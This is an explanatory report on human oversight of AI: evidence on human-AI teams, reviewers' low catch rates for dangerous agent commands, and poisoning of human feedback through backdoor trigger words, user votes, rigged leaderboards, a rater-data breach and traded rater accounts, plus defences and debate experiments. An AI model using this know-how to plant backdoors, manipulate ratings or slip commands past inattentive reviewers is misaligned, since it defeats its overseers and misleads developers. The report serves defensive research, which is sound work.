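*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 in Hedges' g. Contrary to a common assumption, they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

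In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (effect size 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (effect size −0.54). One set of experiments they discuss used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI. The results fit that explanation but cannot prove it, because the analysis compares different experiments.

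Combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions among fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to improve it on open-ended creation (+0.19), although the improvement could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the usual form of human oversight.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of the job. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data for this analysis, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the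 AI working alone. The main finding is more believable because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which used a different set of studies.

In two trials, physicians working with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave its opinion either before or after the physician did. Physicians did better with either order than with conventional resources, but neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

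These studies measure average performance, so they don't settle whether a system needs a supervisor. The supervisor may be there for the one case in a thousand where the system does something disastrous. A person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch that case.

### When the person knows something the AI does not

A supervisor may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's remark in the corridor. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such information. In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates a fixed formula would accept. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the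 most weight in the formula. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this rating. Each time, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice.

Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw its reasoning. In the later rounds, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw a short version and 81.7% if they saw a long one. The extra knowledge raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for those who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one.

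Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to neglect what they knew. The rise in agreement with the AI supports this, since the reasoning could not have accounted for a rating the AI was never given. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Showing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the early rounds, when deferring to the AI was wise, so their smaller improvement partly reflects a better start. The formula was also artificial, and participants never learned whether they had been right. Experts who see the results of their decisions might learn to defer less.

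### What approval rates can and cannot show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to act, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a figure of 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of the requests. A person who rejects 30 at random approves 97% and will usually miss all ten harmful ones. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. Boredom cannot explain that rate, and it may be high because most requests should be approved.

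Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and takes this as a sign that they read plans more closely. They may, but people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, and they have little reason to reject a command to list the files in a folder.

Anthropic tested attention directly by having a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a loss of vigilance, although people who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through them faster from the start.

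Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands it missed, the testers caught six, or 5%. If their catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Adding a person to the check would therefore have helped less than their separate catch rates would imply.

People would probably do better on their own work, because the testers had no codebase of their own to lose and knew they were in a test environment. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it does not report how often people or the automatic check refused harmless commands in this experiment, so readers cannot calculate d′. Still, 13.6% is so low that people might miss most dangerous commands even with real stakes.

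Trębacz and colleagues write that users approve commands whose consequences they don't understand, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both. Many people also set up their tools to skip approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", even though such commands can do almost anything.

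### How well the remedies work

Asking supervisors to decide before they see the AI's advice is among the best-supported measures, and it reduces over-reliance among raters. But participants in Chen and colleagues' study decided first and were still swayed by the AI's reasoning. Earlier use of the AI may also influence the first decision. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) mentions clinicians whose judgements stayed biased after researchers took away the biased AI they had been using. Recording the first answer is still useful because it shows how often supervisors change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

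Explanations have a poor record despite their popularity. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, though the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check than to work out afresh, which may reconcile these results. A link to the line of a contract that contains the deadline meets this condition, unlike three paragraphs on why the deadline is probably Friday. Explanations can also be used to mislead people deliberately. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered explanations to steer people's decisions, and people generally failed to notice anything odd.

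Seeded test cases are harmful-looking actions planted in a supervisor's ordinary work, much like the hidden test items used with raters or the images of weapons that airport security adds to X-ray screens. They are the most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate, and about 100 of them are enough to show a fall from 80% to 60% clearly. They should be spread thinly. Planting 100 among 1,000 actions would make harmful-looking actions common and the reviewer more watchful than usual, while planting 100 among 10,000 would raise the share of such actions by only one percentage point. Approving a planted action must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's study. It is less clear whether such tests also make people better at supervising AI agents.

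Fewer, better-chosen alerts should help with both false alarms and the rarity of harmful actions. Suppose an automatic filter approves 900 of the 990 harmless actions and one of the ten harmful ones. The reviewer now sees 99 actions, nine of them harmful. With the same skill as the attentive reviewer, this person catches about seven harmful actions and raises four or five false alarms, so 62% of the flags are correct. That is one fewer harmful action than an attentive person would catch when reviewing all 1,000, but one more than an inattentive person would. The reviewer never sees the harmful action that the filter approved, so a sample of the approved actions needs checking too.

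A trial of selective warnings supports the idea. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. Because half the cases contained errors, it also provides little evidence about errors that occur only once a month.

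The evidence for workload limits is mostly indirect, such as Mackworth's dial and the decline over Anthropic's sessions, but arithmetic rules out some arrangements. A person who gets 200 requests a day and needs two minutes to understand each one would spend nearly seven hours on approvals. If they also have other work to do, they will not read most of the requests, even if the policy requires it. An organisation can set a limit by timing careful reviews, then plant test cases to see whether reviewers catch a larger share of them on shorter shifts.

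### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

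These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

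Giving a person the right to overrule a system does not necessarily improve its decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough either, since physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when the advice was wrong. To show that its oversight is effective, a provider would do better to measure how many planted errors its overseers catch, and how many sound outputs they reject, under the workload they will have in practice.

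## Protecting human feedback against attack

Most errors by raters, users and supervisors are honest, but some people give false feedback on purpose or break into the systems that store it. Quality checks meant to catch honest mistakes may not stop these attackers, who can study a check and find a way round it.

### Who might attack

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want.

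| Who | What they can reach | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest rater | The items they judge, and sometimes prompts they write | Pay for little work, or a change in the model |
| A coordinated group of users | Prompts and ratings from many accounts | A change in the model, or a different ranking on a public leaderboard |
| An intruder at a data supplier | Stored ratings, rubrics and personal records, perhaps with the power to edit them | Data to sell or use for extortion, or a change in the model |
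| A competitor | Whatever the people it pays can reach | A better rank for its own model, or a rival's training methods |

Attackers leave different evidence depending on their aim. Someone who wants to change a model has to put false ratings in the data. Someone who distorts an evaluation doesn't change the model, but misleads the people who choose between models. A thief may not alter any ratings, but the theft can help with a later attack, because a rater who has the answers to the hidden test items can pass them all and rate everything else falsely.

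### Poisoned ratings

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early demonstration of what a dishonest rater could do. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. The word was meant to make a chatbot help with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They simulated the attack by altering up to 10% of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

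Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, was enough to mislead the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at scoring safe answers above harmful ones fell from 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On prompts without the word, its accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

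An attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, to change the finished chatbot, because the attacker controls neither the answers nor their scores during reinforcement learning. Fewer poisoned comparisons were enough when the models trained for longer or the attack covered only one harmful topic. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the same rater writes a prompt and judges the answers to it, and that the developer reuses those prompts in reinforcement learning.

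Later studies report successful attacks using smaller shares of the data. *SAFER* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Pathmanathan and others in which 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor in models trained with DPO. DPO uses no separate reward model, which may explain why the attack needed less data. In another 2024 study that *SAFER* describes, Wu and others manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of the labels, and the usual defences did not stop the attack. They chose which labels to reverse, as an intruder with the whole dataset could do but an ordinary rater could not. Even for such an intruder, it is hard to predict how reversed preferences will affect the policy, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

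Attacks on human feedback can do damage without involving dangerous content. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that made a model write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a secret word. It also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests that showed a log-linear relationship between the amount of poisoned data and its effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share, raising that share from 0.1% to 1% adds as much to the effect as raising it from 1% to 10%, so the first false ratings have the most effect.

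Percentages may also be the wrong measure of how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on increasingly large collections of text, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant. If 500 false items are enough, they make up 1% of a dataset of 50,000 but only 0.01% of one of 5 million, so adding honest data gives little protection. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, but their work does not settle whether it holds for preference comparisons.

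### False approval from ordinary users

A user has less power than a paid rater who writes prompts and compares answers, because a user can only rate the answers the model happens to produce. Developers have considered user feedback low-risk for this reason, and also because they expect honest votes to dilute a few false ones and earlier research suggested that preference training changes a model's style more than its knowledge.

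Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, challenged these assumptions in simulations with two open models of about 7 billion parameters. The simulated attacker got a model to produce false statements and then approved them. After training on this feedback, the model repeated the falsehoods when asked ordinary questions. The researchers used the method to insert facts about an imaginary animal, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. They report that hundreds of interactions were enough, with no noticeable loss of general ability.

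The experiments are good evidence that votes can change what a model treats as fact. They are weaker evidence about what happens when false ratings are diluted among many genuine ones, because false ratings made up a large share of the data. In one set of experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned. On a service with a million ratings, 200 would be 0.02%. Souly and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that so few could still work, but these simulations don't show it.

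### Rigged leaderboards

Rigged votes can also distort model rankings. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who read answers from two models and choose the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) uses about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to test how easily someone could manipulate the ranking. In these tests, a few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

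A few hundred votes can matter because models with neighbouring ranks are often nearly tied. Each vote involves two models, so the average model in that dataset had about 26,000 votes. If a model won half of its comparisons against equally rated opponents, 380 extra wins would raise its share to 50.7%. Its rating would rise by about five points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to overtake a model rated only slightly higher.

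The most efficient strategies also used votes on comparisons that did not include the favoured model, since each model's rating depends on the others' ratings. An operator who checks only the favoured model's comparisons would miss much of the manipulation. The researchers tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed. They worked on a copy of the voting records to avoid corrupting the real ranking. Their results therefore show how sensitive the ranking is to extra votes, but not how many of those votes would have got past the live site's protections.

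### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, intruders stole data from Mercor, the supplier of expert raters. They got in through LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone published two malicious versions of the tool on 24 March, apparently through a maintainer's stolen account. The versions, which were available for about 40 minutes, contained code that searched a computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

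Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. In a public update on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also said the impact on customers' information was very limited, because many customers use their own platforms for the work.

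*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have much more, up to four terabytes of data. The group posted samples that appeared to include workplace messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims: roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Mercor did not confirm these amounts in either of its June statements.

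The first lawsuit, filed on 1 April, alleged that the breach had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. That figure is compatible with Mercor's description, since 40,000 is only 0.8% of five million. By 22 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). A suit described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* also names two of Mercor's vendors, LiteLLM and Delve AI.

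The OECD incident record *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. An AI wrote that summary from press coverage of the lawsuits, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, software used to detect cheating also increased the amount of data the intruder could steal.

WIRED reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, partly because the breach might have revealed how AI companies select data and train their models. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects, according to The Next Web. In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months, but it did not name Meta.

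These accounts all describe theft. LiteLLM describes code that stole credentials, and Mercor describes downloaded data. Neither company mentions altered ratings, nor do the reports by Nolan and The Next Web, and there is no public evidence that the breach changed what any model learned. A customer can check its ratings by comparing them with copies made before 24 March.

### Traded rater accounts

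A supplier may also not know who is doing its work. AlgorithmWatch's investigation *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people in Facebook groups buying and selling rater accounts for Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, and for similar platforms including Prolific and CrowdGen. The trade exists because Outlier pays according to local wages. A worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Canada, and the account's owner takes a share.

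The reporters posed as a man in Spain, and someone with a Kenyan phone number contacted them and started to open an Outlier account in the man's name. The contact claimed to obtain ten accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document. In another test, they paid a seller $100 for an account, and he demanded $50 more without delivering it.

They also advertised for people to work on an account in exchange for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya got in touch. One showed a Canadian account and said he had used it the week before in exchange for half of its earnings. Another, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

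These people had reasons to exaggerate, and the reporters never watched anyone complete a task on a borrowed account. The investigation is good evidence of a market for accounts, but not of its size. It also does not show that the work done on these accounts is bad, and the man with the Canadian account said that people got suspended for poor work. Outlier did not directly answer whether it could be certain who performs its tasks, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. An Outlier worker in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

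For a developer, the problem affects the data as well as wages. If one person controls several accounts, the ratings from those accounts look like independent judgements. A rating labelled as Spanish may also come from someone who has never lived in Spain, which defeats the purpose of recruiting raters there.

### Defences and what they cost

An identity check when someone joins establishes who opened the account. Repeating the check during work, for example with a short video call, makes the account harder to borrow. But it interrupts honest raters and excludes some people who lack the right documents. It also requires the supplier to store more images of passports and faces, the kind of data that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor.

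If a developer limits how much feedback each person can give, an attacker has to recruit help. With a limit of 100 comparisons per rater, an attacker would need 21 raters to supply the roughly 2,100 comparisons needed to change Rando and Tramèr's chatbot. The developer would also need at least 425 raters to collect 42,500 comparisons, which is expensive if they all need training and impossible if only 50 people know the subject. The limit also applies to accounts rather than people, so someone with 40 accounts could still supply 4,000 comparisons. And it has to be low enough to stop an attack. OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per user for InstructGPT would have let one user submit as many examples as Hillel and colleagues poisoned in that set of experiments.

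Assigning each item to several raters helps when dishonest raters are few and cannot choose their items. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest, and the other 95% always pick the safe answer. With one rater per item, 5% of the labels are false. With three randomly chosen raters and a majority vote, 0.7% are false, at three times the cost. A group that controls 30% of the accounts still wins 22% of these votes.

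A cheaper measure is to have one person write each prompt and another judge the answers, which Rando and Tramèr suggest would make RLHF more robust. If an attacker does 5% of the writing and 5% of the judging, and the developer pairs people at random, the attacker does both on 0.25% of items. This doesn't work when users rate answers to their own questions, unless the developer pays someone else to judge a sample of the answers.

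Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns, such as many accounts approving the same odd claim within an hour. It can examine far more ratings than people could read, but an attacker can spread false ratings out over time to avoid detection. *SAFER* looks for labels that have an unusual influence on safety by examining the features a reward model uses internally. The paper also shows that the same analysis can help an attacker choose which labels to corrupt.

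Provenance records list the account, time, instructions and model version for each rating. They let a developer find every rating from an account that later turns out to be fake. Removing those ratings does not undo their effect on a model already trained on them, so the developer may have to retrain it. The records also make raters easier to identify, so it is safer to store names separately.

A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, reveals later alterations to a file of ratings because changing even one rating changes the code. LiteLLM published checksums for the earlier releases it had verified. A developer can do the same for each batch of ratings, keeping the codes where the supplier cannot edit them. This takes almost no effort, but it cannot detect a rating that was false when the rater entered it.

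Delaying training on new feedback gives the developer time to review it. Reading a random sample can reveal a large attack but will probably miss a small one. If 10% of ratings are poisoned, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned rating. If 200 in a million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only an 18% chance. Reviewers should therefore also read clusters of similar prompts and ratings from new accounts. The delay makes honest users wait longer for improvements, but the developer can still read complaints immediately, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o became too flattering.

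Waiting before installing new releases also protects software. LiteLLM says its official packaged version was safe because it used fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones. A supplier that waited two days before installing any new release would have avoided the compromised versions, which were available for 40 minutes. It would also get urgent security fixes two days late, so it needs a way to make exceptions for them.

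Supplier audits should cover these habits as well as the supplier's own code. Mercor says it now reviews all its outside software, changes its access keys regularly and pays independent researchers to look for weaknesses. A customer can ask for the researchers' findings and a list of everyone who can edit stored ratings. But an audit describes a supplier only at the time it is done. Keeping the work on the customer's own platform limits what a breach at the supplier can expose, but the customer then has to run and secure that platform.

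### When a check punishes honest people

Many checks compare each rater with the majority, because attackers disagree with honest raters. Honest people from a minority also disagree with the majority, as do experts who notice something that others miss.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 honest raters, and 100 of them speak a dialect in which some phrases that sound rude to the other 900 are friendly. Each rater judges 50 items. The 900 agree with the majority answer 85% of the time on average, and the 100 dialect speakers agree 70% of the time. The developer flags anyone who agrees on fewer than 35 of the 50 items.

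| Raters | Number | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Dialect speakers | 100 | 43% | 43 |

None of the 45 flagged people is dishonest, and all but two speak the dialect. Removing them would leave the model with less evidence about how those phrases sound to the people who use them. Later rounds would be worse, because even fewer dialect speakers would contribute to the majority answer, and those who remained would look more unusual.

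A check meant to catch attackers may flag honest raters from some groups more often than others. To test for this, a developer can run the check without acting on its results and compare how often it flags different groups of raters whose identity and expertise the developer has confirmed. Staff can also pose as attackers, with their ratings kept out of training, to measure how many attacks the check catches. If it flags 43% of honest dialect speakers and only 20% of the staff posing as attackers, the developer should not use it to dismiss anyone.

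The next step is to find out why a flagged rater disagrees. If a toxicologist contradicts nine other raters about a dose, someone can look up the dose. If the disagreement is about an opinion, the developer can ask new people from the same group, who have no contact with the flagged raters, to rate the same items. If their answers match those of the flagged raters, the view is probably genuine.

Timing and coordination do not prove an attack either. Speakers of a small language may encourage one another to report bad translations, which produces a burst of similar complaints from new accounts. Unlike an automatic filter that detects only the burst, a reviewer who speaks the language can check whether the translations are bad.

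Comparing raters with others from their own group would flag fewer honest dissenters. But it requires the developer to collect personal information, and a dishonest rater can lie about belonging to a group. The developer could also keep paying flagged raters and hold their ratings out of training until a person has reviewed them. Before discarding any ratings, the developer should recalculate the majority answers without them and read the items where the answer changes.

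## Testing the human part by experiment

Many remedies for rating errors have been tested only once or twice, often on people who are not professional raters. A developer can find out whether a remedy works by applying it to a random half of its raters and comparing their judgements with those of the other half.

### People in the AI's place

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell of OpenAI, argues for such experiments. If people always answered accurately when asked what they want, developers would have to worry only about the learning algorithm. But people lack knowledge and time, and how a question is asked affects which of their biases influence the answer. For example, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, published under the same title, says that people judge the wrongness of an action differently when the question contains the word "morally".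 Irving and Askell argue that only experiments on people can show how much these limits and biases matter.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed that people play the part of the AI debaters, because no AI could then hold a proper debate. Two people argue for opposite answers and a third judges, which tests the human side of debate without any machine learning.

They tried this informally with photographs of cats and dogs. Both debaters saw the photograph but the judge did not, and one debater lied about which animal it showed. The debaters could draw rectangles to mark where they said an ear or a paw was, but the judge saw only the rectangles. At the end each debater could reveal one pixel, which was the only evidence that could not be a lie. The honest debater usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture.

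However, a judge could win by asking each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for someone describing a real picture and hard for a human liar, but it might be easy for an AI. Irving and Askell call such giveaways "tells". An experiment can make debate look safer than it is if the liars have tells or have had little practice.

They also held debates about theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never realised what had gone wrong. In a later debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. These debates show how a misunderstood question can ruin a study, but two are too few to support conclusions about debate in general.

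### What came of the proposal

OpenAI said in 2019 that it would hire social scientists. Barnes and Christiano ran experiments there with human debaters and found the problems of ambiguous claims and hidden errors before AI systems could debate well enough to reveal them. Models can now produce fluent arguments, so recent studies mostly use AI debaters and human judges.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned the proposal into a research agenda. It still recommends using people in place of models to test methods that models cannot yet carry out, and suggests testing prover-estimator debate this way. It also wants researchers to test whether cross-examination helps in human debates, as Barnes and Christiano reported. This is awkward because nobody can copy a person's state of mind from earlier in the debate.

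Other questions on the agenda concern systematic human error, the stability of oversight methods and human auditing:

- Should training give less weight to judgements that raters are unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy?
- If raters can question the model, do they ask the questions that would tell them most?
- Can people judge an AI's reliability from the tone and crispness of its answers, as they sometimes can with human experts?
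- Do small changes to the input of an oversight method produce very different verdicts?
- Which AI tools help an auditor find suspicious changes in unfamiliar code?

AISI also asks whether giving raters more time is worth getting fewer judgements. Suppose raters are right 65% of the time after two minutes and 72% after six. Three quick judgements take as much rater time as one slow one, and the majority of three independent quick raters is also right 72% of the time, so the two options are equally accurate. If the quick raters share a mistake, taking a majority improves accuracy less, and the slow judgement is a better use of the time.

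Interest in these questions has grown. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the institute and Anthropic regard systematic human error as a weak point of debate as an oversight method. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the speed, scale and opacity of AI agents make them very hard for people to supervise.

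Less is known about how much money has gone into experiments on people. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) announced the first grants from a £27 million international fund. It lists cognitive science among the fields supported, but the three projects it describes concern AI design, economics and training algorithms. It promised another round that summer, but the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

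### Designing a study

A study should start with a claim that could turn out to be false. "Reflection improves ratings" is too vague, because almost any result could support it. A better claim is that raters who write down their evidence before giving a verdict will judge more of a chatbot's legal answers correctly than raters who give only a verdict.

Researchers need questions whose answers they know and the raters don't. Recchia and colleagues used 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They wrote new questions or changed existing ones so that participants could not find the answers by searching for the exact wording, and experts verified the answers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own debate statements, which specialists did not check. If each question has two possible answers and 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect rater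 scores only 95%, and a real improvement of 7 percentage points is measured as 6.3.

Next, the researchers randomly assign raters to two groups that differ in a single feature. In this example, both groups get the same answers, pay and time limit, but only one has to write down its evidence. If that group also had more time, the researchers couldn't tell whether the writing or the extra time had helped. Randomising raters is safer than randomising individual items, because a rater who has written down evidence for one answer may go on looking for it in the next. Carro and colleagues went further and showed each person only one debate, which prevents one debate from influencing the judgement of another but requires many more people.

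### How many raters

Suppose ordinary raters are right 65% of the time and the researchers want to detect a rise to 72%. They choose 80% power, meaning that if the rise is real, the study will detect it four times in five. They also choose a 5% significance level, so if the writing makes no difference, the study will wrongly report one about once in twenty times. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately:

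n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.72 × 0.28] / (0.72 − 0.65)² ≈ 690

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because of the square in the denominator, small effects take many more judgements to detect. A rise of 3.5 points would take about 2,800 judgements per group, four times as many.

Judgements by one rater are not independent, because a careful rater tends to be careful throughout. If each rater gives m judgements and the correlation between them is r, the researchers must multiply the total by:

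1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same rater, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group therefore needs about 2,000 judgements, from 100 raters.

| Judgements per rater | Raters per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 690 |
| 5 | about 190 | about 970 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 50 | about 81 | about 4,100 |
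| 100 | about 75 | about 7,500 |

Asking each rater for more judgements soon stops helping. With this correlation, fewer than 69 raters per group would not be enough, however many judgements each rater made. A small pilot study can estimate the correlation. If it is 0.3, each group needs about 230 raters making 20 judgements each.

The experiment also needs many varied questions. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the probability that people assigned to the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Writing down evidence might help with questions about contracts but not with those about criminal law, so the result of a study with only 20 questions may depend more on those questions than on the method.

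Published studies are often too small for the comparison that matters most. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to detect a "medium" effect, which would be a gap of about 25 percentage points between two groups answering a question with two options. They found a 9-point gap between debate and consultancy, with groups of 92 and 80 people. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 500 people per group.

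### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing the main outcome they will measure, the sample size and the planned analysis before they see the data. This stops them from choosing whichever result looks best. If a method has no effect and they test five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, they have a 23% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

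Recchia and colleagues' study shows the value of such a plan. They tested whether research tips written by an AI helped people check that AI's answers. They simulated the study beforehand and found that 106 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48. For practical reasons, they recruited the participants in two waves.

In the first wave, people with the tips were right 72% of the time and people without them 74%, a statistically significant difference. In the second wave, the figures were 75% and 74%. Across both waves, accuracy did not differ significantly. If the researchers had stopped after the first wave, they would have reported that the tips made people less accurate.

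The plan also specified which analysis was the main one. The main comparisons showed no effect, but a secondary analysis that allowed for differences between people and between questions showed that people with the tips improved slightly less. Because the plan included both, readers can see that the evidence leans a little against the tips without mistaking the secondary result for the main one.

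### Does the study measure what it claims to?

A study has construct validity if its measurements capture what it is meant to study. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of oversight because people can score well by copying the AI. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who agreed with every answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than either group achieved.

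The same problem may affect the earlier work that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. In that work, people who chatted with a model did better on a test of factual knowledge than either people or the model alone. Across 399 of those conversations, people who ended with the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who did not (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model, although harder questions could also have led to longer conversations.

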